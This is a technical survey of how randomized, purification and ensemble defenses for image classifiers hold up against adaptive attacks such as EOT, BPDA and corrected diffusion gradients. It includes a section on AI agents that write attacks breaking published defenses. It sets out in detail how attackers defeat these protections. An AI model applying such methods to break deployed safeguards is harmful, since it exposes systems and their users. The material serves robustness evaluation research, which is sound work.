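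Defenders also point out that an attacker with a copy of a deterministic model can test inputs before sending them. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) describes a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of adversarial inputs. The attacker generates a few thousand inputs on his own hardware and sends only the few that pass. If the device picks a detector at random for each input, he can no longer be certain in advance which inputs will pass. He can still estimate each input's chance of success offline and send the best one, but some of his failures will now happen where the defender can see them. Randomness therefore helps most where live failures do the attacker the most harm.

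**Some defenses fix the randomness for each input.** *ADS-C* (2026), a defense against people who copy a model by training on its answers, makes its random choices once per input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also uses a deterministic version, because an attacker could defeat the random one with about five times as many queries. Both defenses assume that the attacker lacks the weights. *ADS-C* acknowledges that fixing the choices leaves a set of inputs that the model always gets wrong. An attacker who has the weights and knows how the device makes its choices can search for these inputs offline. If the choice depends on the exact image, he can also change one pixel slightly to get a new random choice, which again lets him keep trying until an attack works.

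Keeping the choices secret would prevent the offline search. Carlini and colleagues' guide accepts fresh randomness as a legitimate secret if the attacker knows its distribution, but says that a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. (An attacker who controls the device may be able to choose the seed himself.)

If an altered picture fools 10% of random draws, a majority vote over 11 draws is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and an attacker who gets ten tries succeeds with a probability of 0.3%, compared with 65% against single draws. But the device has to run the model 11 times per picture, and the attacker can alter the picture to fool the vote itself. As the number of draws grows, the device behaves more like a single fixed classifier and loses the benefit of unpredictability. Gao and colleagues give an example with two classes of points on a line,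 where voting over enough noisy copies gives exactly the same classifier as using no noise, and so the same robustness. Voting can do better than this when the boundary between classes is more complex, as the certificates for smoothing show.

Voting also makes it safer to fix the draws in advance. A theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) states that a majority vote over $t$ draws fixed beforehand is, with high probability, nearly as robust as the original random classifier if $t$ is at least proportional to $\log |A|$, where $A$ is the set of attacks considered. The logarithm appears because the chance that the fixed draws misrepresent any one attack falls exponentially with $t$. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 steps in either direction, each value has up to 17 options, and the logarithm is about 8,700. Even before any constant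 factor, the guarantee would require thousands of model runs per picture, whereas five copies were enough in Lucas and colleagues' experiment.

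## Do random inputs and activations survive attacks that average?

Random resizing, Guo's transformations and activation pruning all did well in their designers' tests. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked all three by averaging over the random draws and reduced their accuracy to zero. Later work found that many random defenses fail even without averaging.

### The 2018 re-attacks

**Random resizing.** Xie and colleagues' strongest attack used 21 fixed placements and a budget of 10 on the 256-step scale, and it left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues concluded that such perturbations overfit to the fixed placements. Their own attack drew new placements throughout and used a smaller $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (about 8 on the same scale). Gao and colleagues, who later reran it, give its settings as 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. That is 30,000 draws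 per photograph, more than twice the 12,528 placements that Xie and colleagues had thought computationally impossible to cover.

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on ten runs out of ten. By that standard, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on 1,000 photographs, and it made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label every time. The network was therefore wrong on all 10,000 runs, which puts its average chance of a correct answer below about 0.03%. The mixed-strategy argument fails here because the attacker found a perturbation for every photograph that fools nearly every version of the network.

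**Guo's transformations.** The best of Guo and colleagues' transformations had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of 1% of a picture's $\ell_2$ norm. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result, then reduced the accuracy to 0% with a new attack. Guo and colleagues had credited much of their success to the attacker's lack of access to the random draws, but the new attack used only the distribution of those draws.

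The budget for this attack is unclear. The root-mean-square change per pixel value is 0.05 in the paper's text but 0.005 in its summary table. Pixel values in a typical photograph have a root mean square of roughly 0.5, so the smaller figure matches the 1% budget. The larger figure would be about 10%, which is more than the 6% in Guo's own tests and would make the attack weaker evidence against Guo's claims. Gao and colleagues, who worked from the published code, also give 0.05.

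Dhillon and colleagues' iterated attack on activation pruning left 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 0.016, and their best attack left 50.8%. Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. At the larger budget, the model classified fewer than 10% of the images correctly even once in ten runs.

A likely reason Dhillon's attack did so much worse is the numerical fault that made the pruned network's gradients explode. A shortage of draws can't be the main reason, because both teams averaged ten per step.

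### One perturbation for many versions

An experiment in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) helps explain why averaging works. It used Deeplab v2, a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a picture as something such as road, person or sky. Deeplab v2 processes each picture at half, three-quarter and full size. The researchers computed perturbations at one size, or at all three together, and tested them at each size. The network's score measures how well its predicted regions overlap the true ones. The table shows how much of the clean score remained under an iterated attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 256-step scale.

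| Size tested | Attack computed at half size | At three-quarter size | At full size | At all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 18.0% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| Three-quarter | 99.5% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 20.4% |
| Full | 100.0% | 79.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% |

The columns for single sizes support Xie's claim that perturbations overfit, because an attack that ruins the network at one size does much less damage at another. But the last column shows that an attacker can avoid this problem without a larger budget. A perturbation computed at all three sizes does almost as much damage at each size as one made for that size alone. Arnab and colleagues pointed out that the same approach could defeat random resizing.

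They also tried four random changes that leave objects in place: JPEG compression at a random quality, random blur, random color jitter, and conversion to grayscale with random weights for the three color channels. All four helped considerably against an attacker who ignored them, and none changed the score on clean pictures by more than about 2%. They then averaged the gradient over ten draws per step, treating JPEG compression as the identity function on the backward pass. Against this attack, color jitter and grayscale no longer helped, and JPEG and blur helped only marginally. Even that marginal gain may be overestimated, since ten draws are sometimes too few.

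Perturbations made against a network that used JPEG compression or blur worked poorly when the network used color jitter or grayscale. A defender could therefore gain some protection by hiding which transformation the device applies, but an attacker who holds the weights knows which one it is.

### Defenses that had passed an adaptive test

After 2018, designers increasingly tested their defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and breaks all of them, although designers had tested almost all of them this way. It argues that the designers' usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

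One of the thirteen, The Odds are Odd, uses random noise to detect adversarial examples. Predictions on ordinary pictures are sensitive to Gaussian noise, whereas adversarial examples made with PGD or C&W are unusually stable, so the defense rejects inputs that are too stable. The attackers chose a real picture from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that picture's and it reacted to noise in a similar way. According to Gao and colleagues, the attack took 100 steps with 40 draws each and succeeded on every one of 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

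Such a detector catches the examples that existing attacks produce. An attacker who has the detector's code can optimize for examples that both fool the model and look normal under noise.

### Most defenses fail without averaging

To test how often attackers can skip the explicit averaging, Gao and colleagues reran these attacks using the original code but only one random draw per step, changing the number of steps and the learning rate when needed. The attack still included the random transformation or pruning, so each gradient was correct for that step's draw.

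| Defense | Original attack, steps × draws | Success | One draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 steps | 99.0% |
| Random resizing (Xie) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 steps | 100% |
| Activation pruning (Dhillon) | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 steps | 100% |
| The Odds are Odd | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 steps | 96.1% |

An attack on random resizing that makes 200 draws covers at most 1.6% of the possible placements, but it uses a new placement at each step, so the perturbation can't overfit to a few fixed placements the way it did in Xie's tests. The attack on random cropping needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the original, but it then worked with only one crop per step, even though the defense takes a vote over 30 crops.

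These results make the defenses look worse than the 2018 attacks did. An attacker can break them without knowing about EOT by downloading the model, running its code inside ordinary PGD, and taking enough small steps.

To compare attacks fairly, Gao and colleagues count the total number of gradient computations, which is the number of steps multiplied by the number of draws per step. They tested a defense that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. With 50 gradients per picture, an attack with ten steps of five draws and an attack with 50 steps of one draw both succeeded on 100% of pictures when any wrong label would do and on 99.0% when the attacker wanted a particular one.

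Heavier randomness did make averaging worthwhile. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures, used networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained for randomized smoothing, and took a vote over 500 runs. With 1,000 gradients per picture, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong label succeeded 40.3% of the time by averaging ten draws at each of 100 steps, and 34.8% of the time by taking 1,000 steps with one draw each. Gao and colleagues conclude that most published defenses are not random enough to stop even an attack designed for deterministic models.

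Two attacks that need the same amount of computation can take different amounts of time. A graphics chip with enough memory can process all ten draws at once, whereas the steps have to run one after another. An attacker with good hardware may therefore prefer EOT even where single draws would work.

Gao and colleagues think these defenses can still help against attackers who lack the weights, if those attackers have few queries and limited knowledge of the transformations. The benefit seems modest against better-prepared attackers. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defenses, four of which use random input transformations. Its strongest type of attacker labels training pictures by querying the defense, trains a substitute model on those labels, and attacks the substitute. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with no defense.

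### Does randomness add anything to adversarial training?

If a scheme that combines randomness with adversarial training survives all of these attacks, the randomness may have contributed nothing, because adversarial training provides some robustness by itself. To credit the randomness, a designer has to show that the scheme is more robust than the same network with the same training and no randomness, when each is tested against the best attack on it.

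The early results don't show that random inputs and activations survive attacks that average. Xie's resizing kept 86–88% accuracy on an adversarially trained network, but only against an attacker who used the 21 fixed placements. Dhillon's pruning added about 8 points of accuracy to adversarial training at large perturbation budgets, but that gain was measured in the same evaluation that greatly overstated the robustness of pruning alone.

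Closer comparisons exist for some defenses that don't rely on randomness. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which removes the useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to clean up the input, added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

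Combining a defense with adversarial training can leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training uses an attack to generate its examples. If the defense spoils the gradients for that attack, the network learns from weak adversarial examples and remains vulnerable to strong ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that many combined defenses were less robust than adversarial training alone. It links this problem to three of the thirteen defenses it examines, including ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image.

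When a defense uses little randomness, one draw per step gives the trainer a good training attack, but an attacker can break the defense with equally little computation. With a lot of randomness, a trainer who uses one draw per step may train the network on perturbations that are too weak. The trainer can average ten draws instead, but computing the training examples then takes about ten times as much computation, and adversarial training is already slow.

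Small gains are also hard to measure. *DRIFT* lost 6.3 points between 10 draws and 20, so a test with 10 draws could make a random network look five points better than its deterministic version when it is actually no better. Meunier and colleagues measured a gain of about 1 point. Their result concerns separate models rather than noise inside one network, but it suggests that a real gain may be smaller than the error in many tests.

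*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven computing budgets among the common faults of robustness tests, along with mismatched models and unverified attack code. Even an equal number of gradients can favor a random network over a deterministic one. With 1,000 gradients, an attacker can take 1,000 steps against the deterministic network but only 50 against the random one if he averages 20 draws per step. The random network could then seem more robust because the attack on it stopped too early. The evaluator should keep adding steps and draws for each network until its accuracy stops falling.

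An evaluator should also combine attacks picture by picture. If one attack succeeds on half of the test pictures and another succeeds on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture reduces it to zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy under the best attack for each picture. Dhillon's results suggest that, for a random network, the set of attacks should include perturbations computed on its deterministic version.

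### Agents that write their own attacks

In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs an attack tailored to its weaknesses. Even a weak defense therefore had some practical value, since an attacker needed an expert to study it. AI agents can now do part of the expert's work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can write a program that produces adversarial images, given the paper describing a defense and the code that implements it. To build the test, the researchers searched 612,495 papers and found 211 distinct defenses with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of those papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from an online course, whose creators had rewritten them to be short and easy to analyze.

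In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on real implementations broke 21%. By July, they reported that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, so most of its improvement over the older Sonnet model came from handling messy research code.

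Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. But Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't improve its success rate much. They also warn that they simplified some defenses or may have chosen poor settings for them, so a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defense is broken. A failure is even weaker evidence that the defense works, since a human expert or a later agent might succeed. The benchmark includes many kinds of defense, so the 37% is not an estimate for randomized ones.

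The July 2025 results are also more than a year old, and coding agents have since improved, so the current success rate is probably higher. Agents have begun to improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks that use a language model's weights, without human help, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

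## Does more randomness help?

Gao and colleagues needed only one random draw per attack step to break random resizing and activation pruning, because those defenses use so little randomness. A defender can respond by adding more randomness. BaRT chains up to ten transformations in random order, and DiffPure (2022) sends each picture through a diffusion model that adds fresh noise at every step. Both did well in their designers' tests, but those tests used attacks with poor gradients.

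### Better gradients for the Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT through networks trained to imitate its transformations, even for many that have an exact gradient. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense and tested that choice on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran 40 steps of PGD with averaging over draws, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Without an attack, both versions in the table got about 88% right.

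| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient where one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitations worked worse than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel of an imitation network can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, but a crop can move content much farther across a picture 224 pixels wide. The networks were also trained on unmodified pictures, while most of the networks in a chain receive pictures that other transformations have already changed. One bad imitation can spoil the gradient of the whole chain.

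Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defense of this type, using only differentiable transformations and tuning their settings with an automated search. A better attack than ordinary EOT reduced its accuracy on Imagenette to 6.3%, which shows that the 70.8% accuracy measured under ordinary EOT had overstated the defense's robustness.

The better attack reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one estimate. Halving $s$ therefore does as much for the second term as taking four times as many steps. (A network's loss isn't convex, so this is only a guide.) The attack makes three changes:

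- **The loss.** It averages the network's raw scores over the draws, then takes the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one.
- **The gradient.** The network has shortcuts that skip over groups of layers. The attack halves the part of the gradient that passes through the layers, because the part through the shortcuts carries over better from one draw to another.
- **The momentum.** Each step combines several running averages of past gradients, so earlier draws still count.

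Accuracy fell only to 23% with the new momentum but without the new loss, and only to 51% with the new loss and gradient but no momentum. On CIFAR-10, the new attack improved much less on ordinary EOT, lowering accuracy to 29.9% compared with 33.8%.

Adversarial training didn't fix the defense. The new attack needs over 1,000 steps to reach full strength, and the researchers could run only 50 per training example. The resulting network kept 8.7% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 37.1% for a deterministic network with standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it kept 41.3%, compared with 45.3%.

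Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked BaRT with its non-differentiable transformations left in. Their attack, the momentum iterative method over expectation (MIME), averages over $m$ draws at each step and adds the result to a decaying sum of earlier gradients:

$$g^{(i)} = \gamma\, g^{(i-1)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{\hat x_j}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat x_j), y\big), \qquad \hat x_j = t_j\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

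With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, draws from ten steps ago would still have about a third of their original weight.

On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, BaRT kept 3.4% accuracy under the MIME attack with one transformation, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. This is the best evidence that more transformations help. But the attack's formula takes the gradient at the transformed picture, which treats every transformation as the identity function. That approximation probably gets worse as the chain gets longer, and in the Imagenette test it left 11 points more accuracy than exact gradients did. Some of the rise from 3.4% to 43.5% may therefore come from a weakening attack. Even if the 43.5% is accurate, it is below the 52.0% that an adversarially trained network kept in the same tests, although BaRT was more accurate on clean pictures (92.5% against 81.9%).

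### Training for accuracy removes the robustness

Heavy randomness lowers a network's accuracy unless the designer trains the network on transformed pictures. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defense because it pushes the model toward invariance, meaning that $F(t(x)) = F(x)$ for every transformation $t$ the device might draw. Attacking a fully invariant model through its random transformations is the same as attacking it without them, so the transformations provide no protection.

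Their example with points on a line shows the steps in between. One class centers on $-1$ and the other on $+1$, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the undefended classifier answers by the sign of the point. The defense adds Gaussian noise with a mean of 1, which blurs the points and shifts them to the right. Retraining moves the boundary to match the shift, and voting over many draws then cancels the blur. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker may move each point by 0.5, their formulas give:

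| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack, all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the noise seems to help until retraining and voting remove the gain. They prove that in this setting, robustness by that measure always falls as invariance rises. The last column shows that the noise never increases the number of points the classifier gets right under attack. The noise seems to help in the third column only because it makes the classifier get some vulnerable points wrong before any attack, which removes them from that column's count.

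The theorem covers only this simple problem, so the experiments matter more. On Imagenette, Gao and colleagues attacked versions of BaRT that applied up to six transformations, before and after fine-tuning the network on transformed pictures. The attack budget was 8/255, and the defense took a vote over 500 runs. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean pictures above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. They repeated the test with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never succeeded against the original network, but they succeeded much more often after fine-tuning.

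These success rates exclude pictures that the network misclassified before the attack, so they make an error-prone network look more robust than it is, as the third column does. This supports the argument, because some of the apparent robustness came from ordinary mistakes.

Randomized smoothing differs because its certificate measures robustness that the voting classifier really has. In the line example, the certified radius of a point equals its distance from the undefended boundary. Gao and colleagues suggest randomizing over independent parts of a problem, such as different frequency bands in speech, so that an attack on one part doesn't carry over to the others.

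### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which cleans a picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the attacked picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, about 100 for a CIFAR-10 picture, instead of the single step that Carlini and colleagues used for certificates. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognizable. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together, but the theorem doesn't limit how often an attack on a particular picture succeeds.

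DiffPure's reported gains over adversarial training were up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet, and up to 36 points against kinds of attack that the training hadn't covered. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from the originals, increasing the average $\ell_2$ distance from 1.08 to 3.64. This contradicts the usual explanation that purification restores the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purifiers tend to smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely reverse it.

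### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values at every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward through the process and rebuilds the intermediate images. This method needs little memory, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors stay small. According to *ADBM* (2024), later researchers judged the attack that used these gradients to be flawed.

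*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced the denoising with a coarser process with few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation. *DiffAttack* (2023) kept all the steps but processed them in segments, recomputing internal values as needed. These attacks left DiffPure with 48.3% and 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss of more than 20 points eliminated its claimed lead over adversarial training, which was at most 5.4 points.

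*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that even supposedly exact gradients often contained mistakes. In some code, the forward and backward passes stored time in different number formats, and rounding made the recomputed steps drift from the original ones. Over 100 steps, the error grew as large as the gradient. Other attacks ignored guidance, in which a purifier repeatedly compares the emerging picture with the input. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so these attacks had no meaningful gradient against it. Its reported accuracy under attack was about 92%. Against an attack with correct gradients, a vote over 128 purified copies was 26–28% accurate.

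Simple substitutes for the gradient also fail here. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the identity function is a poor stand-in for a diffusion model because the model noticeably changes even clean pictures. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried a trained stand-in on a small nine-step purifier, and the resulting attack did no more damage than random noise.

### One purified copy or a vote

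DiffPure normally classifies a single purified copy. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that testing each attacked picture once understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits it. Kassis and colleagues compared single copies with a majority vote on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures, at a budget of 8/255. They also tested GDMP, a guided purifier.

| Copies per check | DiffPure, every copy right | DiffPure, vote right | GDMP, every copy right | GDMP, vote right |
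|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.6% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 32.8% |

The "every copy" columns are somewhat too pessimistic. The test checked new copies at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error, so with ten copies the attacker had up to 1,000 tries. If purification alone caused an error on a picture once in 100 runs, that picture would almost certainly count as a success for the attacker. Such errors are common, since a single copy mislabeled 11% of clean pictures. *Keep It Real* gives the same warning about its worst-case figure of 14.1%.

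Voting is less exposed to this problem, and it helped even though the attack on 128 copies also averaged 128 draws per step instead of ten. The best result, 47.7% accuracy under attack, is close to what adversarially trained networks achieved in 2018 at the same budget, and DiffPure with voting got 92% of clean pictures right. That is an advantage, but it requires 128 purifications per picture. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, voting over eight copies kept accuracy under attack at only 30–33%.

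The 47.7% figure also depends on the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Kassis and colleagues built another attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels and limits them with a measure of visual similarity. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% with 128-copy votes. This result doesn't measure robustness within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but someone trying to fool a phone has no reason to stay within that limit.

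### How much of the protection comes from the randomness?

Liu and Wei gave the attacker the exact random draw that the device would use. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. When the attacker didn't know the draw and averaged gradients over many random draws (EOT), accuracy was 59.3%. They attribute the difference to bad gradients, because the perturbation that EOT finds has a correlation of only 0.17 with the one that works best against the draw in use. They compare EOT to attacking one model and hoping the result transfers to another.

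Part of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% may be real protection, because an attacker who doesn't know the random draws has a harder problem, as the mixed-strategy argument predicts. But the 59.3% overstates that protection, since better attacks on DiffPure left less than 50% accuracy even without knowing the draws. The 23.7% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can predict or set the random seed.

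Researchers also disagree about whether averaging gradients over random draws is the best attack. Wang and colleagues argue that gradients from different draws can conflict, so an attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable draws. Using corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that this selective attack beat ordinary averaging by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP.

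More noise raises accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy. In *ADBM*'s tests of DiffPure, going from 100 noising steps to 150 raised accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. *NADD* (2026) proposes a purifier meant to reconstruct images well even with more noise.

But unpredictability doesn't seem to be the main reason that more noise helps. When Liu and Wei held the draws fixed and let the attacker know them, going from 10 steps to 150 still raised accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%. They attribute the gain to compression. For a fixed draw, purification shrinks a small ball of pictures around the original from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so the attacker's changes have less effect on the classifier's input. A version that skipped the initial noise and ran only the denoising steps reached 43.0% accuracy at 150 steps.

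## Do ensembles hold up against attacks built for them?

Ensembles should be easier to attack because they have only a few members, so an attacker with the weights can run them all instead of sampling random draws. Ordinary PGD, run more carefully, has broken most ensembles that always combine their members. Ensembles that pick one member at random took a little longer to break, because attacking the exact average turned out to be the wrong approach.

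### Ensembles that always combine their members

Pang and colleagues' ADP, which trains ensemble members to disagree about the wrong labels, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 against ten-step attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, taking 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Running the attack three times per picture lowered it to 7%. For the remaining pictures, the paper used an attack that starts from a heavily altered picture the ensemble already mislabels and moves along the boundary between labels toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times lowered accuracy to zero.

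EMPIR combines three networks by majority vote. One has full precision, and the other two use 2-bit activations with 4-bit or 2-bit weights. The researchers averaged the three networks' class probabilities and attacked the average with 100 steps of PGD. This is a crude target, since fooling two networks is enough to win the vote, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

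A third ensemble gives each member a different yes-or-no question about the classes and treats the answers as an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy was 57% at an attack budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. A sound attack would have pushed the second figure down to about 10% or lower, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat gray, and there were ten equally common classes. The original attack failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those steps and running several attacks on each picture cut accuracy at 0.031 to below 5%.

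Another approach trains each member on a differently transformed copy of the data. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) studied an ensemble of 72 such members, which earlier work had reported as robust even to an attacker with full knowledge. The attacker can compute a perturbation on a shifted, flipped or rotated picture and then reverse the transformation. Liao and colleagues' PGD perturbations against a single member fooled other members 59.7% of the time on average and lowered the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%.

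Ensembles built on transformations that can't be reversed, such as blurring and compression, did better. They kept around 50% accuracy under PGD, and adding members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the transformations rather than the number of models. But they tested these ensembles only with perturbations transferred from other models. An attacker could use BPDA to attack through the transformations directly, so the 50% figure probably overstates the ensembles' robustness.

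### A network that votes with itself

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, builds an ensemble from one network. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, then lets classifiers attached to different layers vote. The voting rule, CrossMax, works on a table of scores with a row for each layer and a column for each class. It subtracts each row's largest score from that row, then each column's largest resulting score from that column, and reports the third-highest score for each class. This stops one overconfident layer from deciding the answer. Each class's score also depends on at most two layers at a time, so the gradient carries little information about the others.

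Persuasive evidence supported the defense. It had done well against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and when its designers altered a blank picture to raise the score for "cat", the result had catlike features, as usually happens with robust models. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the released code and attacked 100 test pictures from each dataset at a budget of 8/255. In the table, each attack below PGD builds on the one above it.

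| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbation computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

When the attack replaced CrossMax only while computing the perturbation, the defense's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell by 21 points, even though the perturbed images still had to fool CrossMax itself. The model's gradients did look like cats, but that didn't make it robust.

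In the first version of this re-evaluation, Fort found a bug that let perturbations grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program. Their results don't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions of the defense, whose weights and training code were not public.

Later methods of training for diversity, such as TRS, did better than ADP but remained far less robust than adversarial training. Still, some evidence suggests that combining models can produce real robustness. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) trained members to resist attacks on different digits. They then adapted a method that proves robustness by bounding a network's outputs, which took little change because averaging the members' scores only adds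 a linear layer. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they certified 72.7% of test images for one model, 78.1% for an averaging ensemble of two, and 85.6% for an ensemble of ten. These proofs hold against an attacker who has every member's weights, but they cover only small networks on an easy dataset.

### How the average gradient misleads

Suppose a device picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. After a perturbation $\delta = (d_1, d_2)$, their outputs on some picture are

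$$f_1 = 0.9 + d_1, \qquad f_2 = 0.9 + d_2,$$

and each is right as long as its output is positive. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The gradients of the two losses have equal size at the start, so their average tells him to lower $d_1$ and $d_2$ equally. If he spends his whole budget this way, he reaches $(-0.71, -0.71)$. Both outputs are then about 0.19, and both classifiers are still right. With $(-1, 0)$ he would have made $f_1$ equal to $-0.1$ and halved the expected accuracy. No perturbation in the budget fools both, because that takes a length of at least $0.9\sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$.

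More steps or better sampling wouldn't help the attacker. With the usual training loss, $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the average loss is 0.60 at $(-0.71, -0.71)$ and only 0.54 at $(-1, 0)$. The attack has found the true maximum of the average loss, but the perturbation there fools neither member, while $(-1, 0)$ fools one, which is all the attacker needed. EOT assumes that a higher average loss means more errors. This is often close enough to true when a single perturbation can fool most versions of a network, but it can fail badly when the members have been trained so that no single perturbation fools most of them.

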